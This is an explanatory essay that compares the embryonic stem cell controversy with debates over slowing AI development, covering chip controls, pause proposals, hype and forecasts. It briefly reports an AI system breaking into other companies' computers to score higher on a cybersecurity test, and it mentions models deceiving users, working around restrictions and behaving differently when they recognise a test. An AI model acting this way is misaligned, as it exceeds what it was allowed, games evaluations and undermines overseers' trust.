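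Chips are the bottleneck. AI chips need a special fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia also gets almost three times as much computing out of each gigabyte in 2026, and that advantage grows to nine times by 2028. Together, these gaps put Huawei's computing output at about half a percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and about one percent in 2028.

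### Chip controls and copied models

China's shortage of advanced AI chips is partly a result of American policy. Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses to sell its most advanced AI chips to China, and it has also restricted the memory and the machines China needs to make its own. But in December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against such sales, estimating that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If that is right, a single licensing decision could shrink the American lead more than a fairly long pause in training would.

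AsiaOne reports that China's own proposed export controls would require Chinese companies to get permission before deploying restricted models overseas, though foreigners could still use the models through websites and apps. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt. If both countries' controls hold, developers in either country will find it harder to take their work abroad, although neither government designed its controls to support a limit on dangerous AI.

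Finished models are much easier to move than data centers. A model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and a trillion of them at one byte each fit on a portable drive. Several Chinese companies publish their weights for anyone to download. Any competent laboratory can multiply stem cells, but a large model is useless without enough chips to run it. Copying also gives the recipient only today's model. Building a better one still takes research and training, although a good copy helps with both.

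Distillation copies a model's abilities without access to its weights. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This costs much less than developing those abilities from scratch. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models, though it is not itself illegal. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

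Their disagreement affects the argument about unilateral limits. If Chinese companies mostly learn from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, because once they caught up they would have no better models to copy. If they mostly rely on their own research, they would overtake the American companies. Nobody outside the companies can say which is closer to the truth, and Chinese researchers will presumably depend on American models less as they gain experience.

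### Threats to leave

AI companies have several times held back a product because of a law or said that a law might force them out of a market.

| Company | Rule | What it said or did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Italian privacy order, March 2023 | Blocked ChatGPT in Italy | Restored it four weeks later with new privacy notices and age checks |
| OpenAI | Draft EU AI Act, May 2023 | Altman said it might leave the EU | He said within days that it had no plans to leave |
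| Google | EU privacy rules, 2023 | Held back its chatbot, Bard | Released it in July, two months after its wider launch |
| Meta | EU privacy and AI rules, 2024 | Held back Llama models that handle images | Its 2025 license still excluded European developers |
| Apple | EU competition law, 2024 | Withheld its AI features | Released most of them in April 2025 |
| OpenAI | California's SB 1047, August 2024 | Warned that engineers and companies would leave the state | Newsom vetoed the bill, and OpenAI stayed when SB 53 became law |

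*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Altman's threat to leave the EU as an example of companies and governments using competition to argue against AI rules. OpenAI later opened an office in Dublin, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign.

These companies were willing to delay a product, sometimes for a long time, but none moved its development. They had little development to move out of Europe, because they did most of their training elsewhere and mainly had customers to lose there. Leaving California, where the research takes place, would not have helped much. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, pointed out that the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were.

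Companies' responses to the European rules and SB 53 are weak evidence about what a stricter law would do. These rules mostly require assessments, disclosures and product changes, which large companies can afford. A company forbidden to train its next model would risk losing its main business, and it might then move, which companies have so far only threatened to do.

### Is the lead worth protecting?

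The usual argument against acting alone is about China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI developers must slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to pursue safety agreements with China while keeping its chip controls. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies said in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and each country has strong reasons not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

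Abiri, a law professor in Shenzhen, thinks governments have taken this reasoning much too far. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and he disputes three assumptions behind it. The first is that extra speed produces a lasting lead. He answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow companies down a great deal, but he thinks good rules often reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that the country that gets ahead without safeguards ends up safer. He expects that country to spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons that its adversaries can use too.

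His evidence of a shrinking gap suggests that a few months of extra speed won't bring lasting superiority, but it also means that a country which stopped would soon lose its lead. He bases his claim that rules help innovation largely on studies of environmental regulation, and a pollution limit on a car factory is a poor guide to a ban on training. His argument works better against scrapping disclosure and testing rules, which take little time, than in favor of a long unilateral halt.

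Others doubt that China is in the race Americans describe. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas (Chan, 2026). But the founder of DeepSeek has said his company is pursuing general intelligence, so Chinese laboratories may not share the policymakers' goal. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh those factors, Americans could not assume they would still control it.

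Most of these writers agree that the American lead is short. They disagree about what would happen if China took the lead, and the stem cell case offers little help on that question. When British laboratories derived more cell lines than American ones, the United States lost some prestige and perhaps some future business, but nobody thought the British would use the cells against it.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

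In late 2026 Anthropic unilaterally postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

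If the delay cost Anthropic six weeks of progress, it would use up 12 to 23 percent of that lead over China. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the effect is far smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the group's model suggests a median delay of two to three days in reaching dangerous capabilities, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so when pretraining starts in January it should benefit from any findings since November.

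The low estimate means that the delay gave the world little extra time, but also that Anthropic gave up very little of its lead. The security work is useful either way, because the company has six more weeks to prepare before there is a model to steal. Altman said that OpenAI also paused its training for a while in 2026, after an AI system broke into other companies' computers to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

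Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try 14 days. Lifland estimates that the longer wait, if applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) puts the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at about four months for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so neither independently confirms the other. Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that an extra year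 or two could greatly reduce the risk, and these waits would provide a fraction of that time.

### An agreement between the leaders

Some people conclude that only an international agreement can work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with current methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

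Their draft starts with the United States and China and adds other countries over time. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised the industry in January 2025, took about four times the 10^24 limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Horinger has about 5,000 times that many. If each chip performs roughly 10^15 useful operations per second, 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold in a week and the 10^24 limit in two years.

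This plan depends on the same features that make data centers hard to move. Few companies can make the chips, frontier training needs thousands of them, and intelligence agencies can look for the buildings and their power supply. But developers keep learning to train capable models with less compute, as Anthropic's recent figures confirm, so Scher and colleagues would also ban some research on algorithms. They suggest enforcing this through interviews and whistleblowers, but it would be much harder to police because a government could hide a few dozen researchers far more easily than a hundred thousand chips.

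Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American technological lead and many of AI's benefits, and that governments do not yet have the political will for it. Lifland would instead have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, before any agreement, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. His group's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good. The risk is that a government that had paused might struggle to judge whether negotiations had failed before its lead of six to twelve months ran out.

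In June, Anthropic proposed something narrower, a coordinated slowdown loosely modeled on the arms control agreements on intermediate-range missiles. It would need the leading developers to take part, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not believe the offer was sincere and said of Amodei, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead." Amodei later delayed his own company's training, but only by two to three days, which is weak evidence against that view.

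Governments have done less so far. While hosting a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced steps toward a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other.

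## Were the cures oversold, and how was the hype corrected?

Arguments about whether to race ahead with AI or slow it down rely mostly on forecasts of what it will do. The stem cell fight also depended on forecasts. Supporters of embryonic research promised treatments for particular diseases, sometimes by a particular date. Most of the dates were wrong by a decade or more, but treatments for a few of the diseases have begun to arrive.

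### What Congress heard

At the December 1998 hearing, Harold Varmus of NIH told senators that "within the course of the next decade or two" the cells might treat many diseases, if not cure them. John Gearhart expected Parkinson's disease to be one of the first targets, with results "in a short period". The next year Lawrence Goldstein, a San Diego cell biologist, saw some hope for Alzheimer's disease in "maybe 5 to 10 years". Tarne (2023), who opposes embryo research, collected these forecasts from the hearing records.

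Famous patients made the case too. The actor Christopher Reeve, paralyzed in a 1995 riding accident, testified in April 2000 at a hearing that senators held mainly to promote a funding bill, according to Russo (2000) in *News Notes*. He listed conditions that the cells might cure, including Parkinson's, diabetes, Alzheimer's and spinal injuries like his own (Christopher Reeve Homepage, *Christopher Reeve Testimony*, 2000). He spoke of "true biological miracles" but also said that much basic research had to come first. Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's, and Mary Tyler Moore, who had diabetes, testified that September (Women's Congressional Policy Institute, *Stem Cell Research Subject of Senate Hearing*).

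Patients weren't expected to be impartial about research that might help them, so scientists' forecasts carried more authority. Senators pressed the scientists to be specific. Arlen Specter, the leading Republican supporter of the research, told one panel of researchers that people in Congress "like to have figures, even ball park figures". He said the scientists would "create an impetus" if they talked about being close and about what the money would do, and an answer that nobody knew would have been less useful to him.

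The most popular figure was 100 million, the number of Americans whom stem cells could supposedly help. The New Atlantis traced it to a one-page opinion piece in *Science* in February 2000 by the head of a patient advocacy group. He had added up the Americans with heart disease (58 million), autoimmune diseases (30 million), diabetes (16 million) and seven other conditions, and reached 128 million. He counted people with both diabetes and heart disease twice, and assumed that the cells might help everyone with each condition. The Democratic Party put the 100 million figure in its 2004 platform.

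That year's election produced the boldest promises. Ron Reagan, the late president's son, told the Democratic convention that treatments for Parkinson's could arrive "ten or so years from now". The day after Reeve died in October, the vice presidential candidate John Edwards said that if John Kerry won, people like Reeve would "get up out of that wheelchair and walk again". There was exaggeration in Britain too, where the fertility scientist Robert Winston said in 2005 that some members of Parliament had voted on embryo research believing that a major treatment was imminent. In a 2008 poll by the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research institute, a third of Americans wrongly thought embryonic cells had already produced a treatment or cure.

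### A forecast for California's voters

The campaign for Proposition 71, the $3 billion measure that created CIRM, promised the state money as well as cures. It commissioned a study from Laurence Baker, a health economist at Stanford, and Bruce Deal of the consulting firm Analysis Group. Their *Economic Impact Analysis* (2004) projected that the state would gain $6.4 billion to $12.6 billion over the 35 years it would take to spend the money and repay the bonds, against a cost of $5.4 billion.

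| Gain to the state | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on the research spending itself | $0.24 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Taxes from growth in biotechnology | $2.2 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Lower state spending on health care | $3.4 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Royalties on inventions | $0.54 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Total | $6.4 billion | $12.6 billion |

More than half of the total came from health care. Baker and Deal assumed that stem cell treatments would cut spending on six conditions (stroke, heart attack, insulin-dependent diabetes, Parkinson's, spinal cord injury and Alzheimer's) by 1 or 2 percent a year, which they called modest. But the savings were to start between five and fifteen years into the program, so the calculation needed working treatments for all six by about 2019, and they had to cost less than the care they replaced. Without the health savings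 and royalties, which both depended on successful treatments, the gains come to between $2.4 billion and $4.6 billion, less than the state would pay.

They also described the result as a return of 120 to 236 percent, which sounds like profit but included the money the state would spend. The profit was 20 to 136 percent over 35 years. Their main figures treated a dollar received in the 2030s as equal to a dollar spent in 2005, and they left the adjustment for a later addendum.

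Voters could have read a more cautious estimate in the official summary of *Proposition 71* (2004), where the state's analyst listed the revenue and savings as "unknown". But the campaign for the measure spent $21.6 million, about a hundred times as much as its opponents. In one of its advertisements, Reeve told voters that they "could save the life of someone you love". Richard Gilbert, an economist at Berkeley, later concluded that California would earn only minimal returns, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Stem cell reality check*. In New Jersey, a similar forecast was for up to $1.4 billion from a $380 million program, according to Levine.

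Claims about cures became more cautious once the money was secure. In 2006 CIRM adopted a ten-year plan that said it was unlikely to fully develop a treatment for routine use in that time. Baker and Deal later wrote a report for CIRM on the agency's economic effects. According to California Stem Cell Report (2008), they based it largely on CIRM's own press releases and documents.

### Why both sides oversold

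Many people stood to gain from optimism. University scientists needed grants, and the Los Angeles Times' *Stem Cell Firms Bet on Big Payoff* (2004) reported that some biotechnology companies hoped Proposition 71 would pay for work that private investors had avoided. *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole* (Trinh and Turner, 2025) explains that a university researcher's tenure, and sometimes her salary, depends on winning grants and publishing in famous journals. She gains by calling a result a breakthrough and is rarely rewarded for announcing that a treatment will take longer than people hoped. Timothy Caulfield, a health law professor at the University of Alberta, told Motherboard about a "hype pipeline" in which researchers, press offices and newsrooms each add some spin.

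Those pressures exist throughout medicine, but the fight over embryos added another. A senator who felt uneasy about destroying embryos might accept it to cure diabetes soon, but probably not to give laboratories a better research tool. Supporters therefore had a reason to make the cures sound major and close.

Their opponents also had reason to promise cures. Few politicians want to tell a paralyzed man that an embryo matters more than his recovery, so they said adult stem cells would help him without harming any embryo. At the hearing where Reeve testified, Senator Sam Brownback said adult stem cell advances "show more promise than destructive embryo research", according to the U.S. Senate record. Most of his examples were animal experiments, including new brain cells in birds and a reversal of diabetes in mice. None has become a standard treatment.

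Richard Doerflinger, speaking for the Catholic bishops in 2001, accused patient groups of denying the facts about adult cells and cited Darwin Prockop's bone marrow research. Prockop had asked the same senators not to overstate his work, and he supported research on both adult and embryonic cells. Opponents' one solid fact was that doctors had cured blood cancers with bone marrow transplants for decades, but this was weak evidence about Parkinson's or paralysis.

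### A fraud and a cancelled trial

In May 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk seemed to have removed a major obstacle to treatment, the risk that a patient's immune system would reject a transplant. He reported in *Science* that his team had cloned embryos from patients with diabetes, spinal injuries and an immune disorder, and had derived 11 lines of hESCs from them using only 185 human eggs. Each line would match its patient, so the patient's body should not reject the transplanted cells.

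A former member of Hwang's laboratory tipped off a Korean television program. Young scientists then noticed on an internet forum that some photographs of supposedly different cell lines were duplicates. Seoul National University investigated and found that none of the lines from cloned embryos existed and that the team had used more than 2,000 eggs. In January 2006, *Science* retracted the 2005 paper and an earlier one from 2004. A court convicted Hwang in 2009 of embezzling research money and breaking the law on buying eggs. The journal's reviewers had missed the fraud, perhaps partly because the field expected the result. In 2013, an Oregon team derived stem cells from cloned human embryos, as Hwang had falsely claimed to do.

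Geron, the company that had paid for James Thomson's research, started the first trial of a treatment made from hESCs in October 2010, in patients with recent spinal cord injuries. In November 2011, after treating four people, it stopped, saying it wanted to spend its limited money on cancer drugs. Bush's funding policy cannot explain the decision, since Geron was a private company and had grown the cells from a line the policy allowed. Doctors who followed the patients for ten years found no serious harm from the cells but little recovery.

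### Measuring the hype

*Is belief larger than fact* (Bubela, Li and colleagues, 2012) compared 13,249 newspaper articles about stem cell therapies with 3,404 registered clinical trials. The articles were mainly about embryonic cells and neurological diseases, while most trials used blood-forming cells, usually for cancers and complications of transplants. Among the 639 trials that tested something new, 69 were for neurological conditions, and only Geron's used embryonic cells. The comparison is crude because a computer counted every article that contained a given term, even in passing, but the gap is so wide that this probably matters little.

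Caulfield and his colleague Kalina Kamenova asked whether Geron's withdrawal had made journalists more cautious. In *Stem Cell Hype* (2015), they read 307 articles published in major American, British and Canadian newspapers between 2010 and 2013. Among the articles that gave a timeline, 69 percent predicted treatments within five to ten years or sooner. The forecasts were about as optimistic after Geron withdrew as before. Kamenova and Caulfield mostly blamed scientists, who had supplied many of the forecasts. Hiltzik (2015), in *New Study*, thought they had been too easy on his fellow journalists, because reporters should know that developing a drug takes years and often fails.

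In 2016 the ISSCR added public communication to its guidelines, asking scientists, companies and journalists to report progress and setbacks in a balanced way. Caulfield and several stem cell scientists explained the new duty in *Science* (Caulfield, Sipp and colleagues, *Confronting stem cell hype*, 2016). That year, in the University of Alberta's *Don't believe the stem cell hype*, Caulfield named bone marrow transplants, some eye treatments and skin grafts for burns as the only proven uses of stem cells.

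The current version, ISSCR's *4. Communications* (2025), requires predictions about treatment dates, approvals and economic effects to be "accurate, circumspect, and restrained". Scientists should review press releases about their own work and try to correct misleading coverage. They should not call a treatment curative without evidence of complete or permanent relief. When a trial misses its main goal, they should say so before mentioning any secondary result that looks better.

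These rules are sensible but hard to enforce. A journal can ask how a scientist obtained her embryos, but no one reviews what she tells a reporter or an investor. Nine years after the ISSCR first addressed the incentives to exaggerate, Trinh and Turner found that they were still strong. They want universities to give less weight to grant totals and famous journals in promotion decisions. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether hype reduces public trust in science.

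### Clinics that sold the promise early

Patients can lose more than trust, because clinics around the world sell stem cell injections that nobody has shown to work. Bubela and colleagues noted that these clinics most often offered to treat multiple sclerosis, stroke, Parkinson's, spinal cord injury and Alzheimer's, the same neurological conditions that dominated newspaper coverage. In 2021, Leigh Turner, one of the two researchers who examined hype in 2025, counted 1,480 American businesses selling such treatments at 2,754 clinics.

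Among the worst documented cases are those of three women with failing eyesight who went to a Florida clinic in 2015. Staff took fat from each woman's abdomen, used it to prepare what they described as stem cells, and injected the material into both her eyes on the same day. All three women lost most of their remaining vision. Each had paid $5,000, and at least one thought she was joining a proper clinical trial, because the clinic had listed a study on the government's public registry.

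Hype was only one cause of this business. Desperate patients have always attracted people with something to sell, and regulators moved slowly. Trinh and Turner argue only that exaggeration provides a "fertile social environment" for fraud, which is consistent with the overlap between the diseases in the news and those the clinics offer to treat. Most American clinics sell cells from the patient's own fat or bone marrow, so opponents of embryonic research who oversold adult cells probably helped the clinics as much as its supporters did. The Food and Drug Administration won an important appeal against a group of California clinics in 2024, but in 2025 Florida allowed its doctors to offer some unapproved stem cell treatments for pain, wounds and joint problems.

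### What has arrived

By the end of 2024, more than 1,200 people had received cells grown from hESCs or iPSCs in trials, according to a survey by Agnete Kirkeby and colleagues in *Cell Stem Cell* (2025). The most important results so far come from small groups of patients.

| Condition | Cell source | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes (Vertex, 2025) | hESCs | 12 at full dose | 10 needed no insulin after a year |
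| Parkinson's (BlueRock, 2025) | hESCs | 12 | No serious harm from the cells; movement improved most at the higher dose |
| Parkinson's (Kyoto University, 2025) | iPSCs from a healthy donor | 7 | 4 of the 6 assessed moved better after two years |
| Spinal cord injury (Keio University, 2025) | iPSCs from a donor | 4 | 2 regained some movement |

In type 1 diabetes the immune system destroys the islet cells, which make insulin. The drug company Vertex grows replacements from hESCs and infuses them into the liver, where they sense blood sugar and release insulin. All 12 patients who received the full dose stopped having the severe drops in blood sugar that had made their diabetes dangerous. Recipients must take drugs that stop their immune systems from rejecting the cells but leave them open to infection. Two of the trial's 14 patients died, one from an infection. The treatment is therefore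 better suited to people whose diabetes is already life-threatening than to the average patient. In late 2025 Vertex postponed the last treatments in its larger trial while it examined its manufacturing.

Vertex's treatment grew out of the work of Douglas Melton, the Harvard scientist who told senators in 1999 that suitable cells for diabetes might be only years away. In 2014, he published a method for making them.

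Parkinson's patients lose nerve cells that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement. Surgeons in both trials injected young dopamine cells into the brain. BlueRock grew its cells from H9, one of the five lines that Thomson derived in 1998 and Bush's policy later allowed. Neither trial had a comparison group that received sham surgery, and Parkinson's patients often improve when they expect to. Fetal tissue transplants looked promising in the 1990s but disappointed when researchers compared them with sham surgery. In 2025, BlueRock began a trial with about 100 patients that compares its treatment with sham surgery.

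Japan approved the Kyoto treatment, which Sumitomo Pharma sells as Amchepry, without waiting for that kind of evidence. The approval, granted in March 2026, is conditional and limited, according to Jackon (2026), in *Japan grants conditional, limited approval to a stem cell-based therapy for Parkinson's*. Such approvals last up to seven years, during which the company must show that the product works. Japan approved sheets of heart muscle made from iPSCs on similar terms, after a trial with eight patients. Conditional approval is a weak guarantee that a treatment works. In 2024 another heart treatment approved this way, made from patients' own muscle cells, left the market after its maker failed to show that it worked.

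The first patient to receive Amchepry outside a trial, a woman in her fifties, had the operation in Kyoto in early October 2026 and has returned to work (News On Japan, *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital*). The official price is 55.3 million yen, or several hundred thousand dollars (塚崎, 2026, *住友ファーマが発売した世界初iPS細胞由来のパーキンソン治療薬は薬価5530万円､これから問われる｢価値｣の証明*).

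Treatment for paralysis, the condition Reeve and Edwards made famous, has advanced more slowly. At Keio University in Tokyo, Hideyuki Okano's team gave iPSC-derived cells to four people within weeks of a spinal injury. Two improved, and one of them could stand without help, but some people recover that much without treatment. In February 2026 the project announced a system for manufacturing the cells, according to *The iPS Cell Breakthroughs Reshaping Drug Discovery for Rare Disease* (2026).

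### Late, and partly right

The optimists were badly wrong about timing. No country approved a treatment made from hESCs or iPSCs within Varmus's two decades. Ron Reagan's ten years ended in 2014, twelve years before the first approval. Baker and Deal needed all six conditions to be producing savings by 2019, but none was. Forecasts based on the history of other technologies did better. George Daley, a Harvard stem cell scientist, reasoned in about 2012 that new biotechnologies take roughly two decades to become successful therapies, and expected effective products in another 10 to 15 years. He may turn out to be right, since that window is 2022 to 2027. He had said elsewhere, though, that it might take "the better part of this century" to make full use of cells as medicines.

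The promises have a mixed record. Diabetes and Parkinson's were on almost everyone's list of diseases to treat, and in both the new cells appear to do the job of the lost ones. Both are good targets because many of their symptoms come from the loss of one kind of cell. Alzheimer's damages many kinds of cell across the brain, and no stem cell treatment for it is close. No patient has received a cure in the ISSCR's sense. The promised savings also look doubtful, because a treatment at Amchepry's price would have to replace a great deal of other care to pay for itself.

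Tarne declared in October 2023 that opponents of embryonic research had won the argument because there were "no successful clinical trials". That was doubtful, since Vertex had already reported that some patients no longer needed insulin. Two of the most encouraging trials, run by Vertex and BlueRock, used embryonic cells, though opponents can point out that the first approved products came from iPSCs.

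### How AI forecasts have fared

Forecasters have also been too pessimistic about AI, which hardly ever happened with stem cells. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve without instructions, and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent in one adapted for the company's models, according to ARC Prize's results in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

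Forecasters have moved their dates earlier as a result. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Before that, even the group's member who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

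Other forecasts have been too optimistic, especially about jobs and money. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists because computers would outperform them within five years. Hospitals are still hiring radiologists. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". That month, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI described models that relied on their first attempts and had difficulty picking out the main findings.

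AI developers keep passing tests sooner than expected, while the benefits people predicted from passing them arrive later. Stem cell research had a similar gap. Brownback's mice recovered from diabetes, but patients needed much more than a result in mice. A benchmark score is also a result under controlled conditions. The ISSCR's rule about reporting a trial's main outcome would be useful for benchmarks because a company can otherwise publicize the 100 percent it got with an adapted setup and mention the 70.3 percent later, or not at all.

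The gap between promises and results should be easier to measure and quicker to close in AI. Before a diabetes trial can report one-year results, doctors must test the cells in animals, then in a few patients at low doses, and then wait a year after the infusion. Anyone with access to an AI model can test it the day it comes out, run the same test a thousand times and publish the score that week, and testing it on mathematics problems puts nobody at risk. Claims about productivity take longer to check, because firms have to reorganize their work before economists can see any effect, but some evidence usually appears within a few years.

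Claims about catastrophe are much harder to check. Researchers cannot run a trial in which an AI system really escapes control. If no disaster happens by a given date, the forecast may have been wrong, the precautions may have worked, or the world may have been lucky. Laboratories can test parts of the claim, such as whether a model deceives its users or works around restrictions, and some models have done both. Estimating the probability of catastrophe from such results still takes judgment, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it.

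### Are warnings of catastrophe hype too?

Trinh and Turner note in passing that people can exaggerate harms as well as benefits, and they list AI among the fields where researchers have documented hype. Some critics think the warnings about AI are exaggerated. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who predict doom and people who predict abundance both believe the technology is enormously powerful, and that both groups distract from harms such as surveillance and bad automated decisions. On this view, a company that calls its product dangerous is also advertising it to investors as powerful, and may prompt governments to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

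The stem cell record partly supports the critics, because forecasts from people with money at stake deserved less trust. But Gearhart was right when he named Parkinson's as an early target, even though he wanted funding at the time. Judging whether a forecast is true therefore requires looking at the evidence as well as at who benefits.

People who take the warnings seriously reply that the hype theory doesn't fit the facts well. Geron never told investors that its cells might kill everyone, and drug companies generally prefer to play down their products' dangers. Many people who issue warnings gain nothing from AI sales, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. People who dismiss the danger can have financial interests too, since strict rules would cost investors money.

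Hinton was wrong about radiologists. A reader who trusts his dates less as a result should also discount the dates in his warnings, without assuming that the danger is imaginary. Warnings from the companies deserve more suspicion when they come with a request for favorable rules, and less when a company accepts a real constraint, such as a long delay or an outside inspector with the power to stop it.

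Forecasts of benefit or harm are most useful when they name a date and something outsiders can observe. The AI Futures Project has done that for AI that can replace the best human researchers, and anyone will be able to check its forecast at the end of 2027. If no such system exists by then, the forecasters will have been wrong about the timing, as Varmus was, and people will still have to work out whether they were also wrong about what AI would be able to do.

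## What was the moral objection, and did a technical alternative remove it?

Supporters of hESC research were embarrassed when cures came later than forecast, but its main opponents objected to the destruction of embryos and would have done so even if every forecast had come true. In 2007 scientists reported a way to make similar cells from human skin, and for a while people on both sides thought the argument might be over.

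### The case against the research

The objection is easiest to examine as four premises.

1. A human embryo has the same moral standing as any other human being.
2. Nobody may kill an innocent human being to benefit other people.
3. Deriving a line of hESCs kills an embryo.
4. Someone who pays for a wrong, or encourages it, shares responsibility for it.

Anyone who accepts all four premises must conclude that derivation is wrong however many patients it helps, and that a government that pays for it involves every taxpayer in the wrong. Scientists agreed that derivation destroys the embryo, and hardly anyone defended killing one person to treat another, so most of the argument was about the embryo's moral standing. Even the ethics advisers of Geron, Thomson's sponsor, listed that question first, according to a paper for the President's Council on Bioethics.

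Opponents argued for the embryo's moral standing from both biology and ethics. They said that from fertilization the embryo is a living human organism that directs its own growth if it reaches a womb. They also said that every adult was once an embryo, and that no later moment turns the embryo into a different kind of thing. Their ethical claim was that all human life has value, whatever its size, abilities or age. The New Atlantis insists that this argument needs no theology, and that seems right, although churches organized much of the opposition. But biology establishes only that the embryo is alive and human. Whether everything alive and human has a person's rights is an ethical question, as the magazine concedes.

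### The replies

Many supporters of the research thought that moral standing grows as a human being develops. A ball of 140 cells has no nerves and has never felt anything. Michael Sandel, a Harvard political philosopher who sat on Bush's bioethics council, compared embryos to acorns. Every oak was once an acorn, but losing an acorn is not the same as losing an oak, even if nobody can name the day when one becomes the other. Opponents answered that a newborn baby can do less than an adult pig, so a standard based on abilities would give the pig higher standing. People who hold the gradual view have to explain why standing stops growing at birth, or soon after, and is then equal for everyone.

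Sandel also imagined a fire in a fertility clinic, where a rescuer can save either a five-year-old girl or a tray of twenty frozen embryos. He had never met an opponent of the research who would admit to choosing the tray. An essay in The New Atlantis replies that a man would save his wife before a stranger, but that this gives him no right to kill strangers for their organs. The reply is correct that choosing whom to save doesn't justify killing the others, but it does less to explain the choice, because the girl is a stranger too and most people would still save her instead of the embryos.

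The most popular argument for the research was that the embryos were going to die anyway. Fertility clinics held hundreds of thousands of frozen embryos, and couples had no plans for many of them. Opponents pointed out that condemned prisoners are also going to die, but doctors may not take their organs first. Supporters had a better argument about consistency, since few of the American politicians who opposed hESC research tried to restrict fertility treatment, even though clinics routinely create more embryos than they use and discard the rest. Italy's parliament restricted both. The argument that the embryos would die anyway also doesn't justify cloning embryos for research, which may be why cloning divided people who otherwise supported the research.

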